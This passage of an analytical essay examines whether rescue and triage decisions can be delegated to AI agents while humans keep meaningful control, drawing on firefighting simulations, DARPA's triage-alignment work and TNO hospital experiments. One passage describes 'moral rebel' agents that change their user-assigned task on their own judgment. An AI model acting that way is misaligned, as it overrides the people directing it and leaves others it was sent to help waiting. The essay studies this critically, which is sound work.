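The simulation also made the moral decisions easier than real ones. The guidelines set out right answers, and simulated firefighters turned back by themselves if a participant sent them somewhere too dangerous, so no participant could get a firefighter killed. Each decision had two fixed options. A person who takes over a real decision may think of a third, unless the system restricts her choices, as can also happen in drone oversight.

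The robots went to the nearest unexplored office, which affected who waited longest for help. None of the formulas scored that choice, so the robots never handed it over. None of the four decisions was about whom to help first, unlike in the experiments in which Van den Bosch and colleagues had people divide patients with an agent.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 5.0 gives the robot another half hour in which it alone may decide whether to risk firefighters' lives for a victim in a hot building, so choosing the threshold is a moral decision. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no value is objectively correct, but defend theirs as at least based on people's judgements.

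Average comfort is a doubtful basis, though. At 4.2 the average person is neutral, so some people are presumably uneasy well below that. People can also be comfortable with a machine because they overestimate it. The 54 people surveyed did not represent the residents or crews of any particular city.

A fire service could reasonably start from such a survey and then decide for itself. Few chiefs could say whether 5.0 is too high, so it would help to translate the number into its consequences. Any chief could say whether the robot should still be making rescue decisions 30 minutes before a collapse. In doing so, she would be giving an advance instruction about who decides, and she could answer for it as the tracing condition requires.

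Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want teams to settle such conditions before a mission, including any measurable thresholds at which the machine should hand over control. In one of their examples, a robot is watching a building when a civilian needs help to get away. Ideally, the robot should ask a person which task comes first.

Webb and Hunt would also consider how much people trust the robot. An unreliable drone near civilians should have little autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building may have a lot. The firefighting formulas have no term for how likely the robot is to be wrong, so a robot with a failing heat camera would keep as many decisions as one with a working camera. Webb and Hunt add that teams formed in an emergency with unfamiliar robots have little time to agree on any of this, and suggest common standards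 within each field, such as the emergency services.

Another weakness of a sensitivity threshold is that a decision can have high stakes without being difficult. Suppose a child is far from the fire, the heat is just above the limit, there are 15 minutes left, and the crew has a clear, protected route. The score is 5.72, so both robots stop to ask what to do, although the answer is obvious. Now suppose there is an hour left and less heat, but two victims in equal need are in different rooms and only one team is free to go in. Choosing between them is a dilemma, but the score is 1.56, so both robots decide without asking. A better system would also consider how much reasonable people disagree about the answer.

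### Noticing what nobody listed

The formulas work only for the four decisions and the features that the firefighters and researchers chose. Suppose a woman refuses to leave until the crew has found her deaf brother. Her refusal may change whom the crew should look for next, but it does not change the heat, the time left or the distance to the fire, so the formulas would not prompt the robot to call the chief. This is the most serious objection to the middle view, because a machine has to recognise a moral problem before it can hand it over.

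A lower threshold would not solve this, because the robot would only call more often about the things it already measures.

A general-purpose language model could read a description of the whole scene and might pick out the brother, but testing whether it does this reliably is hard. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that one model can judge another's moral sensitivity only if testers already know that the judge is morally sensitive. The paper proposes that testers instead change a description in ways that should not matter morally, such as by adding distracting detail, and check whether the model still identifies much the same morally important features. A model that fails this test is clearly unsafe for handing over decisions, but a model that overlooks the deaf brother in every version of the story would pass.

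The early evidence is discouraging. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026) found that large models often reacted too strongly to particular wording, yet held rigid judgements in scenarios where people's shifted substantially. A robot with this fault might call the chief because a report contained the word "child", but fail to call when a report gave the same facts in plainer language. Newer models may do better, but a fire service would still need to test them on messages from real fires, which are short, noisy and often wrong.

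The middle view doesn't require the robot to recognize every moral problem. People overlook them too, and a chief watching six screens may miss the brother as easily as the robot does. The arrangement is worth having if the chief and the robot together miss fewer problems than she would alone. But she has to keep looking for problems herself, and she has less reason to if the robot usually calls her when it should.

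### Time to take over

In the rescue formula, the score rises as the collapse approaches, so the robot calls the chief when she has the least time. If a building is hot and the victims are far from the fire, the more autonomous robot makes every rescue decision until 29 minutes are left, then hands her all the remaining ones. While the victims wait, she has to find out what the robot has done, who is still inside and what each option involves.

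Handing over a decision also takes time. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot whose patient starts to bleed. If passing the decision to the surgeon takes longer than the patient can wait, the robot has to make it. So a machine may be unable to hand over the most urgent moral decisions.

The chief can take over quickly only if she has been following events all along. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that the person in such a team can never fully disengage and must stay "at the ready". In 2025 they thought such teamwork was not yet feasible as a form of meaningful control, because machines still coordinated too poorly with people. Although machines have improved since then, people are no better at paying attention.

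More frequent handovers would keep the operator informed, but they would also have drawbacks. In the firefighting experiment, experienced control was the lowest component in 26 per cent of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12 per cent with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the greater mental effort and think training would help. The experts in the 2024 focus group were stricter about overload. They all thought an operator who misses a moral decision because she has too much to do lacks meaningful control, even if she has formal authority. Two of them were not worried about needless interventions, but in a burning building these also take time.

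The robot can warn the chief before some handovers. Since the rescue score rises by 0.05 a minute, when it reaches 4.5 the robot can tell her that she will have to take over in ten minutes if nothing else changes. She can use that time to look at the pictures and ask questions. The robot can't give this warning when it opens a door and finds someone nobody expected.

The radio link can also fail. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two robots and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant, whose robot had not come to help, said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A robot that relies on calling the chief needs instructions for when she doesn't answer, so the middle view still needs control in advance.

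Firefighting teams are not yet close to using dynamic task allocation. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a newer prototype robot that drives itself and proposes destinations. The operator chooses where it goes and identifies what the camera shows, whereas the simulated robots decided for themselves where to search. Because the operator makes every choice of destination, the robot doesn't need to recognise which of those choices are moral decisions. Participants in four trials with the real robot preferred it to remote control, as did a firefighting expert who saw it on video. But 26 lay people who watched videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, overview and ease of use.

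Verhagen does not see robots that decide whom to rescue as a desirable goal, even if they could satisfy tracking and tracing. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) explores a different approach, in which simulated rescue agents receive a task from a user but may change it themselves when they discover a victim nearby. The five designs differ in when the agents may do so. A robot like this would stop to help an unconscious man in the corridor without waiting for the chief to answer. This could save his life, but the person she had sent it to find could die as a result.

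## The case for delegating to machines that decide well

A robot that changes its own task when it discovers a victim is already choosing whom to help first. On the most permissive of the four views, the chief may leave such choices to the robot when it makes them well enough, even if she is in radio contact and has time to reply. People who hold this view care more about what happens to the victims than about who chooses.

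### The outcome argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which is about weapons. He expects robots to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers' conduct is a low standard to beat. In a survey he cites, about one in ten American troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. A robot has no fear or anger to cloud its targeting, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has identified the person in front of it.

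Enemark rejects the argument but grants its appeal. If machines would commit fewer injustices than soldiers, states seem to have a duty to develop them for the sake of future victims. He replies that even if machines committed fewer injustices in each attack, they could do more harm overall by fighting too fast for people to follow, which would make wars escalate more easily. He also points out that the standard depends on how soldiers behave, so if they behaved worse in future, worse machines would still count as an improvement.

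The worry about escalation hardly applies to rescue, because rescue robots don't cause the fires they respond to. But the standard they are judged against can still slip. A fire service that trained its crews badly could buy a mediocre robot and truthfully report that the robot outperformed them.

Rescue work adds its own reasons to delegate. A volunteer crew may reach a bus crash forty minutes before anyone with triage training, and even a mediocre machine could decide better than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a first-aid certificate. Machines could also make treatment more equal. Suppose two crews start at opposite ends of a wrecked train, and one chief puts children first while the other goes to whoever is closest to death. A passenger's chances then depend on which carriage he sat in. Using a machine to apply the same rule at both ends would remove that difference.

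The chief may also relive her choice for years, even if it was right. Handing the choice to a machine might spare her some of this, but probably not all, because she would still have sent the robot in and somebody would still have chosen the rule it followed.

### The victims' complaint

Suppose that chiefs save 60 of every 100 people trapped in fires, and that a robot choosing for itself would save 66. Six people then die so that a person can make the choice. Defenders of delegation can argue that this wrongs them:

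1. A rescue service owes the people it serves the best help it can reasonably provide.
2. If tests show that a machine chooses better, its choices are part of that help.
3. A service that refuses them makes victims pay with their lives for a human decision they may not have wanted.

We would say much the same of a hospital that kept a less accurate blood test because its doctors enjoyed reading the slides.

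The 66 people the robot saves need not include all of the 60 the chiefs would have saved. The robot might save ten people whom the chiefs would have lost and lose four whom they would have saved. Those four have a complaint too, and Taurek would not let the ten outweigh them. The better answer is again that, before a fire, each resident has a 66 per cent chance of being saved instead of 60. But if the robot's sensors regularly miss one kind of person, those residents can predict that the change will leave them worse off.

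The argument also needs a way to tell whether the human or the machine decides better. Counting survivors settles this only if saving the most people is the right aim, which is itself a moral question. A case for delegating moral decisions therefore needs some other standard. An American research programme has tried judging machines by how closely their choices resemble those of a person whom others trust.

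### In the Moment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the programme, In the Moment, in March 2022. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme deals with decisions that have no right answer and on which experienced people disagree, starting with battlefield triage. Its approach came from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers accept an algorithm's line if it falls within the spread of theirs.

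The analogy is imperfect because an organ has an edge, and the radiologists' lines cluster around it. When medics disagree about whether to treat a victim before his attacker, the middle of their range of views isn't more likely to be right than either end.

Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm. The method for studying it has four steps:

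1. A medic answers triage scenarios, and her choices give her a value on each of several attributes.
2. Researchers set a machine to a target profile, which may be close to hers or far from it.
3. The machine decides a set of scenarios, and an *alignment score* measures how closely its choices match the medic's own.
4. The medic reads the decisions of several decision-makers, rates her trust in each and picks the one to which she would delegate.

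The evaluation team measured four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define roughly as follows:

| Attribute | How far the medic gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are not to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Patients connected with her own unit |
| Personal safety | Her own safety when triage is dangerous |
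| Search or stay | Looking for more patients over treating the ones she has |

Kitware (2025), a software company that builds decision-makers for the programme, uses a related score to check how well a machine matches its target profile. The score is 1 minus the gap between the target value and the average value of the machine's choices. If the target for merit focus is 0.5 and the machine's choices average 0.7, the score is 0.8.

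But averages can hide disagreement. Suppose the target is the profile of a medic who treats a stabbing victim before his attacker but doesn't make a drunk driver wait. If the machine does the opposite in both cases, it and the medic each favour the blameless patient half the time. The machine therefore gets a perfect score of 1, even though the two would treat different patients first every time.

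A medic's concern for their own safety is an odd thing to copy into software. A robot set to a cautious medic's profile would avoid dangers that threaten only a replaceable machine. If the software instead directs other medics, one person's willingness to take risks determines how much danger the others must face.

### Steering a language model

The programme's early work on language models used only written instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) collected 62 triage scenarios that cognitive scientists had written to bring out six attributes, including fairness, moral desert and *continuing care*, the tendency to stay with a patient whose treatment has begun. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded man when she learns that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance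 has room for only one patient. Driving off with the robber counts as high continuing care and unloading him as low.

Hu and colleagues steered a model by giving it a definition of one attribute and a description of how people high or low in that attribute behave. They then added a voting procedure in which the model answers five times under the description they want it to follow and five times under the opposite one. Each answer under the opposite description counts as a vote against the option it picks.

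Suppose they want to favor high moral desert, and the model, instructed accordingly, picks the robber three times and the clerk twice. A simple majority would send the robber to hospital. But if the model also picks the robber all five times when told to favor low desert, subtracting those picks gives the robber 3 − 5 = −2 and the clerk 2 − 0 = 2, so the clerk goes instead. The procedure corrects for a model's bias toward one option regardless of its instructions.

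The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched the target about half the time without steering. With instructions alone, it matched high targets 80 per cent of the time and low ones 76 per cent, and adding voting raised these figures to 83 and 86 per cent. But steering with instructions and voting lowered Falcon's match rate on high targets from 61 per cent to 47 per cent.

Someone has to decide which choices express an attribute, and this can be hard. In one scenario, a medic has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. She can treat three well and leave him the other three, or they can treat all six together and give everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option high in risk aversion. Suppose that under the split each of her patients has a 0.9 chance of survival and each of his has a 0.1 chance, while treating everyone together gives each patient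 a 0.5 chance. Both options then save three people on average, and the number of survivors varies less under the split, which fits the label. But a cautious person might well refuse to leave three patients with a beginner.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) describe *ALIGN*, a system for comparing steered models. In one example, a car accident injures a thief and, less seriously, a man who tried to stop him. An unsteered model treated the thief first, while the same model steered to high moral desert chose the other man for his greater "moral merit". Across all six attributes, steering raised accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 49 to 74 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one, so size made little difference. A model that ignores its target can still score about 50 per cent, because it gives the same answer to the high and low versions of a question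 and usually gets one of them right.

In later work, a simple formula makes the final choice instead of the language model. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model uses worked examples to score every option on every attribute, and the formula then picks the option closest to the target profile.

Say the profile is 0.5 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Treating a blameless stranger first scores 1.0 and 0.0, and treating a comrade who caused the accident scores 0.2 and 0.9. The distances are

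√(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54 for the stranger and √(0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.76 for the comrade,

so the machine treats the stranger. A person can inspect the scores and see why. But the formula counts only what is in the profile, and if nobody includes medical urgency, it plays no part in the last step. The formula also treats a mismatch on affiliation as no worse than an equal mismatch on merit.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it chose correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for written instructions. It did better when the profile had fewer attributes. In triage, Kitware found that its scoring method raised the average alignment score by 31 per cent compared with an unsteered model.

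Newer models can also follow priorities stated as numbers. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. If missing an emergency is *c* times as bad and the chance of an emergency is *p*, the expected harm is *pc* if the patient stays at home and 1 − *p* if the patient goes to hospital. The model should therefore send the patient when *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 50 per cent if *c* is 1 and about 9 per cent if *c* is 10.

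GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed such instructions closely over most of the range. Claude models shifted in the right direction, but by less than the instructions required. When Yamin and colleagues stated no priority, the models still behaved as if they had one, which differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that installs a model without stating the hospital's priorities therefore delegates a moral decision without knowing how the model will make it, and upgrading the model may change the decision.

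### Would medics hand over the decision?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and report results for 64. Each person took the attribute assessment and then saw decisions from machines that were close to their own profile, far from it, or not steered. The slides are undated but probably from 2025. They include tests with several attributes at once, which was a goal of the programme's second phase, and that phase began in April 2025.

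Participants trusted a machine more when its choices were more like their own. The correlation was reliable but small, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Squaring these figures shows that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The rest may depend on how competent the decisions looked or how trusting the participant was in general.

When medics had to delegate to either the aligned machine or the unsteered baseline, they chose the aligned machine 85 per cent of the time.

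But these were forced choices between two machines, and McVay and colleagues report no option to keep the decision or give it to another person. People may prefer the machine that shares their views without wanting to delegate the decision at all. DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a control, which would have made the test more informative, but the reported comparison includes only machines.

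Accounts of the programme's targets contain the same ambiguity. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal as raising the preference for aligned machines over baseline ones from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as raising the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. These goals differ because a medic could prefer an aligned machine to a baseline one and still not want to delegate any decisions to either.

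Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes related trials that British researchers ran in October 2025. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, tested merit and affiliation along with patients' expected length and quality of life. In simulated emergencies, medics judged whether they trusted a "medic" enough to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Hiding this kept prejudice against machines out of their answers, which is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it also means that nobody knowingly agreed to delegate to a machine. A medic who hands patients to a colleague may be counting on a person who can notice a mistake and answer for it, and she might refuse if she knew there was no such person.

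Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans, who knew they were judging AI, to compare imaginary systems of equal accuracy. In 5 of 16 fields, including medical allocation and military targeting, most people preferred a system that reasoned as a thoughtful person would. This gives some support to the programme's hunch that people care how a machine reaches its decisions, but here too they could only choose between kinds of AI or express no preference.

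### From willing to justified

Even if further tests with a human option showed that medics would delegate to machines that share their priorities, it wouldn't follow that they should. A medic who favours her own unit will tend to trust a machine that favours it too, and the alignment score is just as high for a shared bad priority as for a shared good one.

In war, the Geneva rule allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a machine that faithfully copies such a medic could break the law more consistently than she does. Dstl's example of affiliation is milder because it assumes comparable injuries and uses the patient's background only to break a tie. Still, a coin toss could break the tie without implying that a stranger matters less. In the case of the thief, merit was more than a tiebreaker, because the steered model made the more seriously injured man wait.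 The model also relied entirely on the scenario's description of who was to blame, and a report from a real emergency may get that wrong.

Medics don't treat all differences alike. Keswani and colleagues describe research in which medics would delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own group. To capture this, a machine would need limits on some differences that agreement on other attributes could not offset, and a plain distance formula has no such limits.

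A profile can also copy faults that its owner would disown. Keswani and colleagues imagine a manager who sincerely values applicants from varied colleges but keeps hiring from elite ones. They think a machine should follow the reasoning people endorse, not every pattern in their behaviour, and suggest showing people such conflicts so that they can correct either the model or themselves. A machine built this way could decide better than the medic it copies, since it would apply her considered priorities even when she was exhausted, but it wouldn't correct a prejudice she endorses.

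Individual profiles also undermine one of the best reasons for delegating. If each machine copies its own chief, the passengers at the two ends of the train are again treated differently. To give everyone the same standard, a service must choose one profile for all its machines, and a mistake in that profile then affects every patient instead of the few whom one medic reaches.

Shared values are only part of what makes delegation sensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that people should consider a machine's values together with the accuracy of its beliefs and its *reach*, meaning the actions available to it. Suppose smoke makes the chief misjudge victims' conditions so often that she picks the person she would choose with accurate information in only 70 of 100 cases. A robot with better sensors judges conditions correctly in 85 cases, but in 10 of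 those it makes a choice she would reject because it weighs the victims differently. She would endorse the other 75 choices, so she does better by her own standards if she delegates. If the robot's different weighting led to 20 such choices, she would endorse only 65 and would do better to decide herself.

The same paper proves that being willing to delegate whatever decision arises requires far more. Even if the machine shares all of a person's values, she must defer completely to its expectations about the world. If their values differ, those values must still be almost perfectly aligned. A good record with four attributes in military triage falls far short of these conditions, so it would support delegating only particular kinds of decision in conditions like those tested.

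The programme can reply to the charge that it builds prejudice into machines by saying that it measures these attributes and does not endorse them. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes an investigation of *whether* alignment affects willingness to delegate, and *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, from one of the programme's teams, uses similar wording. DARPA also involves specialists in philosophy, law and policy. The reply is a convincing defence of the experiments, because researchers can't find out whether medics trust a machine that favours their own unit without showing them one. A medic who learns that she has a high affiliation focus may also decide to change.

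The argument is less convincing as a defence of what may come later. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as supporting algorithms that people trust "to independently make decisions" in emergencies such as battlefield triage, and Kitware says the second phase is working towards delegation with people off the loop. If developers must raise the share of medics who prefer their machine, they could do so by matching the medics' prejudices.

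A fire service using these methods could first decide which attributes may vary from chief to chief. It could set every robot to ignore merit and affiliation, and let only the choice between searching and staying follow the chief's profile. Reasonable chiefs differ on that choice without treating anyone as worth less. The service would have to answer to residents for the priorities it fixed.

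## What triage experiments show about human control

A fire service that fixes its robots' priorities in advance has formal control of them, but whether the people on duty stay in control once the work starts depends on how they behave. TNO, the Dutch research organisation, studied this in two experiments in which people triaged patients in a simulated hospital during a pandemic, with different kinds of help from an agent. Seven health professionals took part in November 2020 and 21 lay people in February 2021.

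In each round, sixteen patients arrive in quick succession, and the hospital has too few intensive-care beds for those who are seriously ill. Each patient's card shows an invented face and lists symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family and profession. The participant plays the doctor and sends each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Participants first worked alone and then tried three of the team design patterns.

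| Design | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gives statistics and recommends where to send each patient | Decides about every patient |
| Dynamic task allocation | Triages some patients and leaves others to the person | Triages the rest and can change the division |
| Supervised autonomy | Triages everyone, using priorities the person stated beforehand | Watches, without being able to step in |

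The three designs roughly match the strict view, the middle view and control by instructions given in advance.

### Seven professionals

Four of the seven participants had done triage as volunteers, for example for the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals, though van der Waa and colleagues at one point call them ambulance nurses. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer, thinking aloud during the task and answering open questions after each round. This method is good for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but seven people are too few to show how common a reaction is. Everyone also tried the designs in the same order, with supervised autonomy last.

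The professionals found decision support strenuous, but they felt in control and responsible for the patients, and five of them ranked decision support first. They liked the speed of dynamic task allocation, but most had trouble keeping track of what was going on. The agent could fill the last intensive care bed while a participant was still considering a patient for it, so several felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own.

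Supervised autonomy made all seven participants uncomfortable. None felt that answering questions about their priorities had given them control, even when they noticed the agent following their answers, and they felt less responsible for the patients than in the other rounds. Van der Waa and colleagues attribute this largely to delay. Participants saw the effect at once when they took a patient back from the agent, but their questionnaire answers took effect only later, in decisions about patients they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suggest that the agent could show participants the simulated consequences of their instructions, which is close to the rehearsals Devitt wants before a mission.

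Supervised autonomy differed in more than delay, because participants also lost the power to overrule the agent. The one person who favoured this design did so only on condition that people got that power back. A round with the same advance instructions and a veto would have shown whether the delay or the loss of the veto mattered more. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend roughly that combination, in which people settle as many moral decisions as they can beforehand and make last-minute corrections in real time.

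A laboratory experiment suggests that the feeling of control can fade even without a long delay. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used people's tendency to perceive the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is. Psychologists treat this as a sign of an immediate feeling of control. Participants pressed a key, the computer spoke a direction, and a small ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points, all in about a second. On average, participants perceived the gap between their key press and the computer's voice as about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was, but they did not perceive the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement as shorter.

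Didion and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had caused the movement. Those who had chosen the direction mostly said yes, and those who had only told the computer to pick one mostly said no. The experiment is an indirect test of how people feel about the final outcome, because it involved a ghost rather than a patient and the second gap started with the computer's voice, not the person's own action. But defenders of advance control can use the result to respond to the professionals' discomfort. A chief who has specified exactly whom a drone should reach first may rightly judge that she decided the matter, even if it doesn't feel that way when the drone arrives.

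### Explanations that nobody had time to read

All three designs included explanations, such as which facts about a patient had mattered most or why the agent recommended the ward and not intensive care. Participants seldom read them because patients kept arriving and getting worse. One professional watching the autonomous agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Several participants suggested pictures instead of text. In the interviews, participants still called the explanations useful, so a designer who relied only on the interviews would have overestimated how much the explanations helped during the task.

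Trust in the agent also gave people less reason to read its explanations, which are supposed to correct misplaced trust. One participant disregarded the explanations because he took the agent to represent other doctors. Another, asked about the agent's advice, said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to sort the same patients as if beds were unlimited.

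### Twenty-one lay people

For the second experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues recruited 21 well-educated people aged 19 to 47, none of whom worked in or studied medicine. Participants used a simplified version of the "code black" protocol, which Dutch hospitals feared at the time they would soon have to use. The simulated hospital had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Everyone triaged one group of patients alone, answered questions about their personal values, and then tried the three designs in random order.

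In dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, the agent gave each patient a score:

score = symptoms + (fitness + age + gender + family + profession) / 5

Symptoms count 1 if mild, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe. Each of the other terms lies between −1 and +1. Fitness has fixed values, and the rest depend on the participant's answers. If the participant had no preference about age or profession, the value comes from the guidelines. A patient with a score of at least 3 goes to intensive care, one with a score of at least 2 but below 3 goes to the ward, and anyone below 2 goes home. If the right kind of bed has run out, the patient gets the next level down.

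Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 and a married female nurse of 62 arrive as patients, both with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

| | Librarian | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Family | −1 | +1 |
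| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Score | 2 − 4/5 = 1.2 | 2 + 3/5 = 2.6 |
| Decision | Home | Ward |

If the participant had given the opposite answers to the few questions on the form, the two scores would be swapped and the librarian would get the hospital bed.

In dynamic task allocation, the agent passed patients to the person when the patients' scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the person when a shortage forced it to give a patient less care than their score called for. The half-point rule identifies choices between people with similar claims, which the simulated firefighting robots could miss.

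The researchers measured three components of control. *Subjective control* is how far people feel in control. Participants reported this by rating four statements and saying how content they were with four of the team's decisions. *Normative control* keeps the team within the official guidelines, and the researchers measured it as the share of decisions that a triage expert accepted. *Moral control* makes the team act on the person's own values. To measure it, the researchers scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 otherwise.

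| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Felt control | No significant difference between designs |
| Compliance with guidelines | 54% overall; highest with dynamic task allocation, then decision support; supervised autonomy did not differ significantly from working alone |
| Agreement with personal values | Close to zero everywhere; no significant difference |
| Survival after one simulated day | Higher with decision support and dynamic task allocation than with supervised autonomy |
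| Moral load | Lower with supervised autonomy than in any other round |

### Did people feel in control?

The paper's abstract reports that participants felt more engaged and could exercise more control when the agent advised them or took some of the patients. However, their ratings of how much control they felt didn't differ significantly between the designs. The test statistic was 6.17, below the threshold for significance of about 7.8. Contentment with the decisions didn't differ significantly either. The analysis of felt control included 19 people, too few to rule out a real difference.

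Part of the confusion comes from how the researchers sorted their questions. In the first study, they used eight statements to prompt discussion of control. In the second, they used four of the eight to measure felt control and the other four to measure *moral load*, the burden of having to make moral choices. Only moral load differed significantly between the designs. If they had used all eight statements to measure "control", they might have found a difference in that too.

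The four statements that remained are also a poor measure of control. They cover whether the participant kept an overview, felt time pressure, made appropriate decisions and achieved a good distribution of care, but not whether the participant could have changed what happened. As Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, a participant who watched the agent allocate the beds sensibly could be satisfied with the distribution without having influenced any decision.

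The result for moral load is hard to interpret because the four statements used to measure it cover both distress and responsibility. Three are about inconclusive guidelines, reluctant choices and discomfort, and the fourth is "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients." A participant's load could therefore fall because she was spared a painful choice, which is one argument for letting a machine choose, or because she stopped feeling responsible for the patients. The professionals' interviews suggest that the latter happens, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a person to answer for the outcome.

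Two lighter forms of help, an adviser and an agent that took some of the patients, did not significantly reduce moral load compared with working alone.

### Why only 54 per cent?

A shortage of beds could force participants to violate the guidelines, so an average compliance of 54 per cent does not necessarily mean that they ignored the guidelines nearly half the time. The expert, who had worked as an ambulance nurse for over twenty years, judged all 64 patient cards one by one without knowing how many beds were free. If the expert thought five of the sixteen patients in a round belonged only in intensive care, and it had three beds, at least two of them would have to go elsewhere. Both decisions would count as violations, whichever patients the participant chose.

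Some participants may also have broken the guidelines on purpose. Under the guidelines, a severely ill but fairly fit patient goes to intensive care. A participant who expects worse cases later might judge that this patient will probably survive on the ward, and keep the intensive care bed free. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants did this and so followed the guidelines better for the group as a whole, but they concede that their experiment cannot show whether participants used this strategy or whether it worked. If participants did use it, the measure penalised them for the kind of foresight that is supposed to be a reason for having a person in charge.

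Comparing the designs avoids some of these problems, since every round had the same number of beds. Dynamic task allocation did best and decision support second best. But each design had its own group of sixteen patients, and the groups were similar but not identical. If the patients for dynamic task allocation happened to be easier to place, that alone would raise compliance. The round without an agent is even harder to compare because it always came first, when participants had the least practice.

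The scoring formula may also explain part of supervised autonomy's poor result. For example, a participant might favour women and parents but have no view on age or profession. A severely ill, very fit single man of 30 who works in an office would then score 3 + (1 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 + 0)/5 = 2.9, even with the highest value for fitness. The agent would send him to the ward even if all three intensive-care beds were empty, breaking the guidelines because it applies the participant's preferences. Under dynamic task allocation, the participant could have triaged him herself.

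The result is a reason to be wary of simple formulas, but it is weaker evidence about how well control in advance could work. Nobody rehearsed the instructions, and participants could not see what their answers would do and then revise them. The agent was also crude. It could not save a bed for a sicker patient or read the short history on each card. An agent that used a current language model could read these histories and might have done better. The survival figures also call for caution, because they come from a model of patients' health that the researchers wrote themselves and do not claim is medically valid.

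### The questionnaire about values

Overall, the measured agreement between people's personal values and their decisions did not differ significantly from zero. On a scale from −1 to +1, average agreement ranged from −0.22 with dynamic task allocation to 0.12 with decision support. Taken at face value, this would mean that people's values had no influence on their decisions even when they worked alone.

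Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked whether age, gender, family situation and profession should each count when intensive-care beds were scarce and, if so, in which direction. Participants could answer without picturing anyone who would lose a bed as a result. The researchers now think people need a conversation or a vivid situation to work out what they believe.

Research on kidney transplants supports the view that people's answers to moral dilemmas are unstable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants were over 99 per cent consistent when one patient had an obviously stronger claim. In three contested cases, they departed from their usual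 choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. They took longer over those answers, which suggests that they weren't being careless. They changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, which is when a machine most needs information about a person's preferences.

A formula may also fail to capture people's priorities. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of choice. Half used thresholds or other rules in which a factor's weight changes across its range, four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgements. The TNO formula could not represent a person who thinks that having children should break a tie but never outweigh fitness. It gave gender and family the same weight for everyone who said they mattered at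 all.

Still, poor answers cannot be the whole explanation. Under supervised autonomy, the agent applied each participant's answers to every patient. Its decisions should therefore have agreed with those answers, even if the participant had put little thought into them, but the agent's average was −0.14.

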